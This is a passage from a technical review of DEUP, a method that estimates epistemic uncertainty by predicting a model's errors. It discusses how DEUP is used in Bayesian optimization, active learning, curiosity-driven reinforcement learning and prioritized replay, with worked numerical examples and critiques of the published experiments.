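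In the two-round example, the predicted loss is the posterior variance multiplied by k. Within each round, DEUP therefore ranks the candidates in the same order as their posterior variance. k matters only if the learner combines the estimate with another quantity, such as the predicted value of each candidate.

Jain and colleagues used a similar arrangement in their higher-dimensional searches. The main predictor was a Gaussian process, whose variance was the error predictor's only input. They describe this as calibrating the variance to match squared errors on held-out data. The searches improved, which is evidence that DEUP can correct a posterior method, but the corrected version still needs the Gaussian process.

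A flexible error predictor can reorder inputs as well as change the scale. In the straight-line example, the excess loss falls to zero and then rises again as the variance increases. An error predictor could learn this curve from the variance alone and rank x = 0 above x = 0.577, the reverse of their order by variance. But it would have to learn a new curve as the training set grew, because the variances would shrink while the losses stayed the same.

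In the image experiment, DUE's spread, used directly, had a rank correlation of 0.378 with the ResNet-18 losses, compared with 0.401 for an error predictor that received the spread and the bit. A function that always increases with the spread would leave the rank correlation unchanged, so the error predictor must have reordered some images here too, unless the two figures refer to the errors of different classifiers.

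DEUP doesn't always need a posterior. The error predictor reached 0.403 using density and the bit, without any spread estimate, which is also better than DUE's spread alone. But the error predictor that received only the image did worse than DUE, so DEUP's advantage in this experiment depended on additional models of the training data.

### What the extra models cost

Those models have to be trained and updated. Jain and colleagues estimate that training DEUP with density and posterior spread takes about as much computation as training an ensemble of five networks. The image experiment needed five temporary classifiers, each trained on 80% of the images, as well as the final one. If training time is proportional to the number of images, these six runs together take as long as five runs on all the images (5 × 0.8 + 1 = 5). The density model and DUE also needed six training runs each, so the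 total could well have been higher than for a five-network ensemble.

DEUP can require training the main predictor more than once, which some descriptions of it obscure. The *deup* software package, released by Sanderink in 2026, is described as needing "no ensembles, no Bayesian retraining". This is accurate for an error predictor that uses ordinary inputs, but one of the package's examples uses five-fold cross-validation, which requires training five temporary copies of the main predictor.

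DEUP needs much less extra computation when its parts already exist. With a large held-out set and a fixed main predictor, it can require just one additional model. A Gaussian process provides its variance along with its prediction, so using that variance as a feature adds almost no computation. The stock-ranking model already had to be retrained every month, which produced held-out errors without extra folds. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* calculates that a five-member ensemble would have needed 545 full training runs over the 109 months. DEUP needed the original 109 runs and a much smaller error model for each month from the 20th onwards. That error model used 14 features of the stocks, the market and the ranker's own scores. It saved computation partly by omitting estimates of density and posterior spread, the features that Jain and colleagues found most useful for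 a changing training set.

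## Choosing which points to label or test next

When the goal is to find the highest value of an unknown function, such as the synergy between two drugs, a candidate where the model is badly wrong is worth testing only if its true value could beat the best one found so far. The rule in the two-round example, which always picks the candidate with the highest predicted loss, doesn't take this into account. Sequential model optimization therefore scores each candidate with an acquisition function that combines the uncertainty estimate with the predicted value.

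### Expected improvement

Let b be the best value observed so far, and suppose the learner's belief about the true value V at x is Gaussian, with mean f(x) and standard deviation s(x). Testing x improves on b by V − b if V is higher than b, and by nothing otherwise. The average of this gain is the expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[ max(0, V − b) ] = (f(x) − b) Φ(z) + s(x) φ(z)

z = (f(x) − b) / s(x)

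Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and φ(z) is its density at z. Expected improvement rises with both the prediction and the standard deviation, so a candidate with a mediocre prediction can still score well if the prediction is uncertain enough.

The usual method, GP-EI, takes both numbers from a Gaussian process. Jain and colleagues keep the formula but take the mean from the main predictor and the standard deviation from DEUP, and call the result DEUP-EI. Under squared loss, u(x) is in squared units, so

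s(x) = √u(x)

A negative estimate has no real square root, so it has to be clipped first. If it is clipped to zero, the expected improvement is f(x) − b, or zero if the prediction f(x) is below b.

Suppose the best value so far is 10 and there are two candidates, G and H. Both halves of the table use the same main predictor and differ only in the uncertainty estimate.

| | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | 9 | 9.5 |
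| Standard deviation from the posterior | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected improvement | 0.004 | 0.198 |
| Excess loss from DEUP | 4 | 1 |
| Standard deviation from DEUP | 2 | 1 |
| Expected improvement | 0.396 | 0.198 |

A learner that uses the posterior's standard deviation tests H, because G would have to exceed its prediction by two standard deviations just to match the current best. If the model's held-out errors at points like G are typically 2, G becomes the better choice.

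The learner's choice also depends on the noise estimate. If the predicted loss of 4 at G consisted of 3.75 noise and 0.25 excess loss, the standard deviation would again be 0.5 and the learner would choose H again.

Excess loss doesn't indicate the direction of an error, and the Gaussian formula treats both directions as equally likely. If the main predictor always overestimates in that region, testing G can't find an improvement.

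### Searches on synthetic functions

Jain and colleagues first tried DEUP-EI on the one-dimensional function they also used to compare features, with a different set of six starting points in each of five runs. The error predictor took x and a Gaussian process's variance as inputs. GP-EI tended to get stuck on local peaks, needed more than 50 steps on average to reach the highest peak, and did worse than testing points at random. An ensemble of three networks also got stuck, as did MC dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to make its predictions vary.

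The second function, Levi N.13, has two inputs and many local peaks. With the same settings, DEUP-EI was the only method that consistently reached the maximum in under 56 evaluations.

These two comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate, because GP-EI also predicts with a Gaussian process while DEUP-EI predicts with a neural network. Either difference could explain the result. The ensemble and MC dropout used the same network architecture as DEUP-EI, so they are fairer comparisons, although the ensemble's three networks give only a rough estimate of variance.

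The ten-dimensional search is a cleaner test because both methods used a Gaussian process as the main predictor, and DEUP-EI differed only in recalibrating the Gaussian process's variance against held-out errors. Both searched for the maximum of the Ackley function, a standard benchmark with one highest point and many lower peaks around it. In three runs with 20 starting points each, GP-EI got stuck on local peaks, while DEUP-EI consistently reached the maximum.

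The last experiment limited the search to 120 evaluations on Ackley functions of several dimensions. The baseline was TuRBO, which fits Gaussian processes in small "trust regions" instead of one model for the whole space. Jain and colleagues recalibrated the variances of these local models in the same way. Over three runs, the recalibrated version consistently found higher values than the original, especially in higher dimensions. TuRBO's developers had much longer searches in mind, and in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019) they ran it for 10,000 evaluations on a 200-dimensional Ackley function.

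All four experiments used noiseless synthetic functions, so they didn't test DEUP's subtraction of aleatoric uncertainty. With three to five runs per method, they can reveal only large differences between methods.

### Stronger baselines

Gaussian-process search has improved since those experiments. A Gaussian process has one or more lengthscales, which set how far apart two inputs must be before their function values are nearly unrelated. Points in a high-dimensional space are far apart, so a lengthscale that works in two dimensions can make every untested point in a hundred dimensions look equally unknown. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) made the prior favour longer lengthscales as the number of dimensions grows. With this change, standard search clearly outperformed the best specialised methods on several real-world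 tasks.

Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, identified another problem. Many searches fit a separate lengthscale for each dimension, but the data constrain these lengthscales only through the distances between pairs of tested points. Ten points form 45 pairs, so in more than 45 dimensions some combinations of lengthscales fit the data equally well but give different predictions at new points. Tang and colleagues used one shared lengthscale instead and often found better values, even on functions that varied faster in some dimensions than in others. Separate lengthscales gave better results only when those differences were very strong.

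This result complicates the argument for DEUP, because the shared-lengthscale model was misspecified and still often gave better search results than the more flexible one. With little data, misspecification can be a smaller problem than having too many parameters to fit. The Ackley function also varies in the same way along every dimension, so a shared lengthscale should suit it well.

*Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) modifies TuRBO by adjusting the complexity of each local model to the size of its trust region. The modified version beat the original on all three synthetic functions, at every dimensionality tested.

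GP-EI's failure on the ten-dimensional Ackley function may therefore have come partly from its settings. If so, DEUP was correcting a variance that a better prior would have got right. Repeating the experiment with a current Gaussian process, with and without the error predictor, would test whether DEUP still helps.

### Drug combinations and noisy searches

In *RECOVER identifies synergistic drug combinations in vitro through sequential model optimization*, Bertin, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2023) tried a DEUP-style estimate on real measurements. Several of them, including Bengio, had also worked on DEUP. They simulated a search through published results for pairs of cancer drugs by hiding most of the results and revealing them in batches as the algorithm selected them. Their acquisition function was the upper confidence bound, f(x) + κs(x), where f(x) is the prediction, s(x) is the estimated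 uncertainty, and a larger κ means more exploration. Setting κ to zero gives "greedy" search, which ignores uncertainty.

In the main simulation, s(x) came from an ensemble of five networks, and each batch contained 30 pairs. Greedy search and the upper confidence bound both found 80% of the most synergistic 1% of pairs in about 15 rounds, compared with less than 20% for random choice. The two methods did not differ significantly, so using the uncertainty estimate gave no measurable benefit.

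In a second simulation, a separate network learned s(x) from the main network's errors, and the upper confidence bound could outperform greedy search. But this simulation also used batches of five and a different synergy score, and either change could explain the improvement. The simulation didn't compare the DEUP-style estimate with an ensemble under the same conditions. Bertin and colleagues used an ensemble of 36 networks when they ran the search in a laboratory.

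Bertin and colleagues didn't subtract noise from the DEUP-style estimate. Laboratories had tested 1,960 combinations of two drugs and a cell line more than once, and the team used these repeats to estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach given the noise. They could also have used the repeats to try to estimate a(x), the noise at each point, and subtract it.

Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Decoupled PFNs*, give better evidence on whether removing noise helps a search, though they didn't test DEUP. They used two public networks, TabICL and TabPFN, which learn from many synthetic datasets and can then make predictions for a new dataset without retraining. Because the training data were synthetic, the noise at every input was known. Bergna and colleagues trained one version of each network to separate noise from uncertainty about the underlying function, and another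 to output only the total of the two.

One experiment used expected improvement to tune the settings of other machine-learning models, a task with noisy results. Removing the noise from the predicted uncertainty led to better final settings on five of eight such tasks with TabICL and four with TabPFN. TabICL's average rank among eight search methods was 2.50 without the noise and 3.62 with it. On smooth synthetic functions with little or no noise, TabPFN's ranks were almost the same, at 2.60 and 2.80. Removing noise therefore seems to help some noisy searches, but not reliably.

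Recent independent work has tested DEUP's estimates more than the points chosen using them. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, DEUP was one of the two worst of 17 methods at ranking inputs by their known epistemic uncertainty. That benchmark used fixed regression datasets, so it doesn't show how well DEUP would guide a search, but it is a reason not to assume the Ackley results carry over to other problems.

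Sanderink found a different difficulty when using DEUP to decide how much to invest in each stock. Investing less where the estimated uncertainty was higher failed. The estimate was closely related to the strength of the model's signal, with a median rank correlation of 0.616, so this rule reduced investment in the stocks with the strongest signals. Some of this relationship is built into the measure of error, which is how far a stock's actual rank is from its predicted rank. Even if the actual ranks were random, the average error would be half the length of the list for a stock predicted to come first, compared with a quarter for one predicted to come in the middle.

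### When the goal is a better model

A search for a maximum needs only one good result, so an isolated candidate is worth testing if its own value might be high. In active learning, the learner instead chooses inputs to label so that the model becomes more accurate across all the inputs it will be used on. A label's usefulness therefore depends on how many other predictions it corrects, which excess loss at the labelled point doesn't measure.

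Suppose a pool contains 12 unlabelled inputs. One is noisy and one is an outlier, and neither resembles anything else in the pool. The other ten are similar to one another, so if the model's prediction is too high for one of them, it is probably too high for the rest. To keep the calculation exact, assume that the model is a correctly specified Gaussian process, so that posterior variance equals average excess loss.

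| | Noisy input | Outlier | Each of the ten similar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Excess loss | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Expected loss | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Information about the function | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Information about predictions | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Fall in total excess loss | 0.1 | 3.2 | 11.1 |

In an example pool with one noisy input, one outlier and ten similar inputs, a learner that selects by expected loss labels the noisy input, where there is almost nothing to learn. Selecting by excess loss avoids that mistake and picks the outlier. But labeling any one of the ten similar inputs removes more than three times as much excess loss as labeling the outlier, because it improves all ten predictions.

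The last row comes from a formula in *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026). Let C(j, x) be the posterior covariance between the function's values at inputs j and x, and let σ² be the noise at x. One label at x reduces the total variance over the pool by

Σ C(j, x)² / ( C(x, x) + σ² )

where the sum runs over every input j. For the outlier, only its own variance counts, which gives 4²/(4 + 1) = 3.2. The similar inputs have a correlation of 0.9 in this example, so the covariance between any two is 1.8, and labelling one of them gives

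(2² + 9 × 1.8²) / (2 + 1) ≈ 11.1

Outliers are sometimes worth labeling. Once one of the ten similar inputs has a label, labeling a second would remove only about 2.8, so the outlier should come next.

### Information about what?

Many active-learning methods choose the label with the highest expected information gain. This is the average amount by which a label would reduce the entropy of the learner's beliefs about some quantity, and the choice of quantity matters. The most common version, called BALD, measures information about the model's parameters, or about the whole function in the case of a Gaussian process. For a single Gaussian label it equals

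½ log( 1 + excess loss / noise )

when the model is correctly specified. In the example, BALD also selects the outlier. It takes account of how noisy the label would be, but not of whether anyone needs the information.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) show in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that labels can provide a lot of information about a function while barely improving the predictions a user needs. In their example, the function is modelled by a Gaussian process whose values become unrelated over distances of more than a few units, and the user needs predictions only between 0 and 1. Ten labels spaced 10 apart, from 10 to 100, give about 3.5 units of information about the function, and a hundred labels spaced 100 apart give about 35. Almost none of that information helps with predictions between 0 and 1.

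The problem gets worse as the pool grows, because a larger pool contains more obscure inputs for BALD to pick. In one experiment, accuracy fell as the pool grew, although the new inputs came from the same distribution as the old ones.

Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much a label at x would reduce uncertainty about the outcome at a random input like those the model will be used on. In the example, it selects one of the ten similar inputs. Across a range of datasets and models, EPIG often led to more accurate predictions than BALD, and the gains were largest when the pool contained many irrelevant inputs.

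*Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) derives variance reduction, BALD and EPIG from one framework by changing the loss and the quantity to be learned. The value of a label therefore depends on the purpose. In the example, labelling the outlier would be the best choice if the prediction for the outlier were the only one that mattered.

### Using excess loss in active learning

DEUP gives one number for each input, which corresponds to the variance C(x, x) in the formula above. The sum also needs the covariances, which describe how errors at different inputs are related. An error predictor trained in the usual way doesn't supply these, however accurate it is.

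A rough remedy is to multiply each input's excess loss by the number of similar inputs in the pool. This gives 1 for the noisy input, 4 for the outlier and 20 for each of the ten similar inputs, which ranks them correctly. But it assumes that similar inputs have similar errors, and it doesn't account for noise in the new label. Another option is to shortlist inputs with DEUP, then use a Gaussian process or ensemble to estimate how widely each label would affect predictions.

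Jain and colleagues present active learning as a use for DEUP, but none of their experiments measures whether labels chosen by excess loss make a model more accurate overall. Bergna and colleagues ran this kind of test with their own networks. They started with 1,024 labelled examples and added another 1,024, one at a time, from a pool of 5,000. Selecting by epistemic variance gave a lower final error than selecting by total variance in seven of ten comparisons, but the improvement was never much more than 1%. The small gains are not surprising, since both rules ignore how a label changes predictions for other inputs. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best strategy for active learning differs from the usual epistemic-uncertainty scores.

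Choosing points is harder when the model may be misspecified, because the covariances come from that same model. In the straight-line example, labelling the points with the highest excess loss made the line worse on average, because the labelled points no longer represented the inputs the line was meant for. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) analyses the general problem and proposes an acquisition function that favours points that are informative, are representative, and do not amplify the effect of the model's errors on the fit. In tests with misspecified models, it outperformed choosing by expected information gain alone.

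## Exploration and replay in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent learns by taking actions, each of which moves it to another state and may earn a reward. It can only observe outcomes in states it has reached, and if rewards are rare, random actions may never lead to one. Researchers therefore often add a "curiosity" reward for visiting unfamiliar states. In the simplest version, the agent trains a model to predict its next observation, and the curiosity reward is the model's prediction error.

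### The noisy television problem

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes a thought experiment in which such an agent finds a television showing static. The next image is always unpredictable, so the agent keeps collecting rewards for watching. A coin flip would attract it in the same way. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a noisy television in a virtual maze and found that it drastically slowed learning, although in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

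Suppose an agent can visit either a corridor or a television. The corridor's outcome is always 8. The model first predicts 0 there, and each visit halves the gap between its prediction and 8. The television's outcome is −3 or 3 with equal probability, and the model always predicts the true mean, 0.

| Visits to the corridor so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the corridor | 64 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
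| Squared error at the television | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| The same, minus noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks the highest squared error leaves the corridor after two visits, even though the model's predictions there are still off by 2, and watches the television forever. Subtracting the noise from the error reduces only the television's reward, to zero, because the corridor has no noise. The agent then stays in the corridor until there is nothing left to learn there.

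If the noise estimate is too low, the agent stops learning early. With an estimate of 7 instead of 9, the television still gives a reward of 2 per visit, so the agent leaves the corridor after three visits, when the model is still off by 1.

Subtracting noise does not always keep the agent from getting stuck. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* notes that a limited model class, a poor learning algorithm or missing information can cause the same problem without any true randomness. If the model class is the cause, DEUP would keep sending the agent back to the same state, as in the straight-line example.

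### Curiosity rewards that subtract noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed an early reward of this kind. They had described it in February 2021, the month DEUP first appeared, in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*. One network predicts both the next observation and its variance, and the reward, averaged over the parts of the observation, is

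(observation − prediction)² − η × predicted variance

where η is a weight, set to 1 or 2 in the 2021 experiments. The network learns the variance with a Gaussian likelihood, so the variance can include misfit, and the agent may lose interest in something it could still learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that the variance may be unreliable in unfamiliar states, which are the ones a curious agent seeks out.

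They tested the method in the video games Mario and Space Invaders, with an extra action that replaced the next game frame with a random photograph. Their agent did better than three other curiosity methods when this action was available, but without it, two of those methods did better than their agent.

A third game, Bank Heist, has a natural trap for curious agents. The banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves a maze and re-enters, and an ordinary curious agent learned to keep leaving and re-entering endlessly. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it explored less of the maze. Subtracting the predicted variance made the agent explore more but score lower, so game scores can be a misleading measure of exploration.

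A more recent method trains a separate network to estimate the noise. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, update the main model on each new observation and train the second network to predict the error that remains. The reward is the error before the update minus this prediction. In DEUP's terms, the second network supplies a(x), and a single observed error replaces e(x).

The test used a grid in which half the cells always show the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels and the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the model's average error on the predictable half after 35,000 steps, over five runs.

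| Curiosity reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus learned noise estimate | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus true noise | 1.74 |

A model that had learned nothing and predicted one half for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent that followed raw prediction error learned essentially nothing about the predictable cells. The learned noise estimate worked almost as well as the true noise, but Bhaskara and Wang tested it only in this one small world, where the noise is the same in every random cell.

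Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward progress instead of estimating noise. Their error predictor estimates the logarithm of the previous model's error, and the reward is that estimate minus the logarithm of the current model's error. In the corridor, where each visit cuts the squared error to a quarter, the reward would be log 4, or about 1.39, and at the television it would be zero. Hou and colleagues argue that methods for separating noise from ignorance often need so much data that noise dominates early exploration.

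### DEUP-DQN

An agent can also be wrong about how much reward its actions will bring. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, with rewards counting for less the later they arrive. Q-learning improves its estimate of this value after each step by comparing it with a target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

δ = y − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The difference δ is the temporal-difference (TD) error. If the current estimate is 10, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best next action has an estimated value of 12, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 and the TD error is 11.8 − 10 = 1.8.

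DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network for Q. Jain and colleagues added an error predictor to it and called the result DEUP-DQN. The error predictor receives only the logarithm of the density of visited states around s, and learns by least squares to predict δ² for each action. After some warm-up episodes, the agent usually chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + κ e(s, a)

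where e(s, a) is the predicted squared TD error and κ sets the size of the bonus. The agent still takes a random action some of the time.

Jain and colleagues tested DEUP-DQN on CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Over five runs, it reached lower regret (the reward lost compared with ideal play) sooner than DQN with occasional random actions, DQN with dropout, and Bootstrapped DQN, which uses an ensemble. They call the experiment a proof of concept and leave more complex environments to future work.

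DEUP-DQN doesn't subtract an estimate of noise from its predicted error. This matters little in CartPole, where the physics is deterministic, but the result doesn't show how the agent would handle a "noisy television", a source of random observations that it can never learn to predict. Because density is the only input, the error predictor also can't distinguish a noisy state from a learnable one that the agent has visited equally often.

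The bonus also has a units problem, since Q is in units of reward and e is in units of reward squared. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would multiply Q by 10 but e by 100, so κ would need retuning. Taking the square root of e, as DEUP-EI does with its uncertainty estimate, would avoid this.

### Choosing which memories to replay

DQN stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Each transition consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. A common refinement, prioritized experience replay (PER), gives transition i a priority p_i equal to the size of its TD error and replays it with probability

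p_i^α / Σ p_k^α

where α controls how much the priorities matter. This brings the noisy television problem into the agent's memory. A transition with a random reward can have a large TD error even after the network has learned the average, so the agent keeps replaying it.

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* proposes a different priority, UPER. It borrows DEUP's decomposition but doesn't train an error predictor. Its estimates come from an ensemble of ten networks, each of which outputs many quantiles of the distribution of future reward instead of a single average. If θ is one quantile from one network, then

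total = average of (y − θ)² over all quantiles and networks

aleatoric = variance across quantiles, after averaging each quantile over the networks

epistemic = total − aleatoric

priority = ½ log( 1 + epistemic / aleatoric )

Suppose two networks each output two quantiles, 6 and 12 for the first and 8 and 14 for the second, and the target is 13. The squared differences from the target are 49, 1, 25 and 1, and their mean, 19, is the total uncertainty. Averaging the quantiles across the networks gives 7 and 13, whose variance is 9. Subtracting this from the total leaves an epistemic part of 10, which gives a priority of about 0.37.

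The epistemic part consists of the squared gap between the target and the overall mean (9), which includes errors both networks share, and the disagreement between the networks (1).

However, the subtraction doesn't remove all the noise. The squared gap is computed from one noisy target, so on average it equals the excess loss plus the noise. The total therefore includes noise twice, from the target and from the spread of the quantiles, and the subtraction removes only the second. The paper's supplementary derivation contains both terms. The table shows the effect on three transitions, using average values and assuming that the networks agree and have learned the noise correctly.

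| | Learned, very noisy | Learned, slightly noisy | Not yet learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Excess loss | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Squared TD error | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| UPER's total | 200 | 2 | 11 |
| UPER's epistemic part | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| UPER's priority | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.20 |

The epistemic part equals the squared TD error, so using it as the priority would still favour the very noisy transition. Dividing by the aleatoric estimate puts the unlearned transition first. Subtracting the aleatoric estimate from the squared TD error would, on average, give the correct excess losses of 0, 0 and 9, but with one target per transition, many individual values would be negative.

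The priority has the same formula as BALD in active learning. The paper tested UPER in three settings:

- **Bandit:** Five options had the same average reward but different amounts of noise. Over ten runs, UPER learned the averages more accurately than PER, which replayed the noisiest options too often. It did about as well as a priority based on the true error.
- **Gridworld:** Random rewards near the start distracted from a larger, certain reward at the end. UPER learned faster than PER, which in turn learned faster than uniform replay.
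- **Atari:** Across 57 games, with three runs each, UPER had a higher median score than PER throughout training. It also beat an identical ensemble that used TD errors as priorities.

Another Atari comparison kept the ensemble and changed only the priority. Prioritizing by epistemic uncertainty alone did worse than UPER. The paper's explanation is that large uncertainty isn't necessarily easy to reduce, but the leftover noise could also be responsible.

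The Atari results probably overstate UPER's advantage somewhat. The researchers tuned its learning rate and two other settings on five games, including Asterix and Chopper Command, which they present as examples of its largest gains. The rival ensemble used the settings chosen for UPER. In a smaller test with a different learning algorithm, C51, UPER did better than PER on four of five games and about the same on the fifth. However, the researchers had picked games where earlier work suggested PER was ineffective or harmful.

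The extra computation was modest because the ten networks shared most of their layers. Training took about 162 hours, compared with 150 for PER.

### Moving targets

Part of the outcome y in Q-learning is the agent's own estimate of the next state's value, whereas in ordinary supervised learning y is observed. A TD error can therefore come from the target as well as the prediction.

Suppose state 1 leads to state 2 without a reward, and state 2 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values of states 1 and 2 are 9 and 10.

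| | Neither state learned | Only state 2 learned | Only state 1 learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for state 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Estimate for state 2 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Target for state 1 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Squared TD error at state 1 | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| Squared error against the true value | 81 | 81 | 0 |

An error predictor trained on squared TD errors would give state 1 no bonus in the first case, where its value estimate is badly wrong, and a large bonus in the third, where its estimate is correct. Subtracting noise can't fix this, because nothing in the example is random. DEUP's decomposition still holds if the average target is treated as the truth, as it is in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, but then the Bayes predictor changes whenever the targets change.

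DQN usually calculates targets with a "target network", a copy of the Q-network that it updates less often. This makes the targets steadier but not more accurate.

DEUP-DQN trains its error predictor on transitions from the replay buffer. The Q-network also trains on these transitions, so its errors on them could be lower than on unseen data. Jain and colleagues argue that because the Q-network's targets keep changing, even a familiar transition normally counts as unseen data. This is plausible early in training, but once the targets settle, replayed transitions become ordinary training examples.

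Sujit, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss*, argue that a held-out model is ill-defined in reinforcement learning because the agent's changing behaviour keeps changing the data. They adapt RHO-LOSS, which subtracts a held-out model's loss from the current model's, by using the target network in place of the held-out model. Both losses use the same target, so its noise cancels on average. Over five runs on each of four groups of tasks, their method had a higher combined score than prioritized experience replay (PER).

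Their priority measures how much worse the current network is than its older copy, so it is good at finding transitions the network has forgotten. But if both networks are equally wrong about a transition, its priority is close to zero, just as for pure noise.

Another option is to measure the loss against the total discounted reward that the agent later collected. This total doesn't depend on the network's estimates, so it would reveal the error at state 1 in the first case. But it includes the randomness of every later step, which makes the noise harder to estimate. It also depends on how the agent behaved at the time, so old totals go out of date as the agent improves.

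## Checking whether the estimates are right

Anyone with new data can check an error predictor by comparing its output with the losses that actually occur. Excess loss is harder to check, because an observed loss also includes noise, and one outcome per input can't separate the two. Most published tests of epistemic uncertainty therefore measure something else:

| Test | What it measures | Score that would do best |
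|---|---|---|
| Correlation with observed error | Whether high estimates go with large errors | Expected loss, including noise |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Whether inputs from another dataset get higher estimates | How much likelier the input is in the other dataset |
| Interval coverage | Whether outcomes fall inside the predicted intervals as often as they should | Spread of outcomes around the prediction, including noise |
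| Regret | Whether high estimates go with high excess loss, where it is known | Excess loss |

Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best score for detection depends only on the inputs, not on the outcomes or the loss. If a model trained on summer temperatures also predicts winter ones perfectly, its excess loss in winter is zero, but a detection test still counts a low score there as a mistake.

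Perfect estimates of excess loss can also fail a test based on observed error. Consider three equally common inputs:

| | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Excess loss | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Expected loss | 9 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose a model accepts the inputs with the lowest scores and declines the rest. Paplhám and colleagues calculate the average excess loss of the accepted inputs, which they call regret, and average it over every possible share of inputs accepted. They then rescale the result so that a perfect ordering scores 0 and a random ordering scores 1.

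If the score is the true excess loss, the model accepts J, then K, then L. The average regret is 0 for one input, 0.5 for two and 2 for all three, and the mean of these averages is 0.83. Random ordering gives a mean of 2. Scoring by expected loss changes the order to K, L, J, and the averages become 1, 3 and 2, so the mean is the same as for random ordering.

The usual test of selective prediction makes the same calculation with expected loss in place of excess loss. The two tests give opposite verdicts on the same scores:

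| Score used | Regret test | Selective prediction test |
|---|---|---|
| True excess loss | 0 | 1.59 |
| True expected loss | 1 | 0 |

### DEUP on unfamiliar images

Jain and colleagues tested DEUP on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how well each method ranked SVHN house numbers by the classifier's loss, and how often a random house number received a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image. The results are averages over three runs:

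| | Rank correlation, ResNet-18 | Rank correlation, ResNet-50 | Detection, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.287 | 0.312 | 0.894 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.381 | 0.401 | 0.933 |
| DUQ (distance from typical examples of each class) | 0.376 | 0.399 | 0.927 |
| DUE | 0.378 | not reported | 0.929 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.465 | 0.933 |

DEUP was better at ranking losses but no better than the ensemble at detection. It also had the highest rank correlation for all 16 kinds of distortion in CIFAR-10-C, a set of altered CIFAR-10 photographs.

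The loss on the house numbers is unusual. The classifier gives a separate probability f_i(x) for each of its ten classes, and the correct answer for a house number is "no" to all of them. The loss is therefore

−Σ log(1 − f_i(x))

If the classifier gives one class a probability of 0.99 and the rest nearly zero, the loss is about 4.6, compared with about 0.69 if it gives that class 0.5 instead. The test therefore measures whether DEUP can predict which unfamiliar images the classifier will label confidently.

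Jain and colleagues didn't subtract noise in this experiment. This doesn't affect the ranking of house numbers, which all have the same correct answer and therefore no noise. It could affect detection, because an ambiguous CIFAR-10 photograph can have a high expected loss without being unfamiliar. They wrote that measuring this noise would require a human study, but the repeated labels in CIFAR-10H had been available since 2019.

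DEUP also had training that the other methods lacked, because its error predictor learned from the errors that classifiers made on held-out classes. Some of its advantage may come from this training. But an error predictor that had the same training and received only the image did worse than the ensemble, so the training alone wasn't enough.

### DEUP on drug combinations

The second test used measurements of how well 1,385 pairs of drugs worked together on one cancer cell line. Jain and colleagues used 40% of the pairs for training, 30% for validation and 30% for testing. The main results, averaged over three runs, were:

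| | Correlation with size of error | Highest possible correlation | Log-likelihood | Coverage of 68% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.14 | 0.56 | −20.1 | 11.4% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.30 | 0.59 | −14.3 | 10.8% |
| DUE | 0.12 | 0.15 | −13.0 | 15.2% |
| DEUP | 0.47 | 0.63 | −3.5 | 36.1% |

The second column is needed because even a perfect uncertainty estimate cannot predict each individual error. With Gaussian errors, the correlation between the true standard deviation and the size of the error is at most √(2/π), about 0.80, and it is lower if the standard deviation varies little. Jain and colleagues estimated this limit for each method by simulating errors from its predicted distributions. DEUP reached 75% of its limit and the ensemble 50%. DUE reached 80%, but with a margin of ±79 percentage points, because it gave nearly every pair the same uncertainty.

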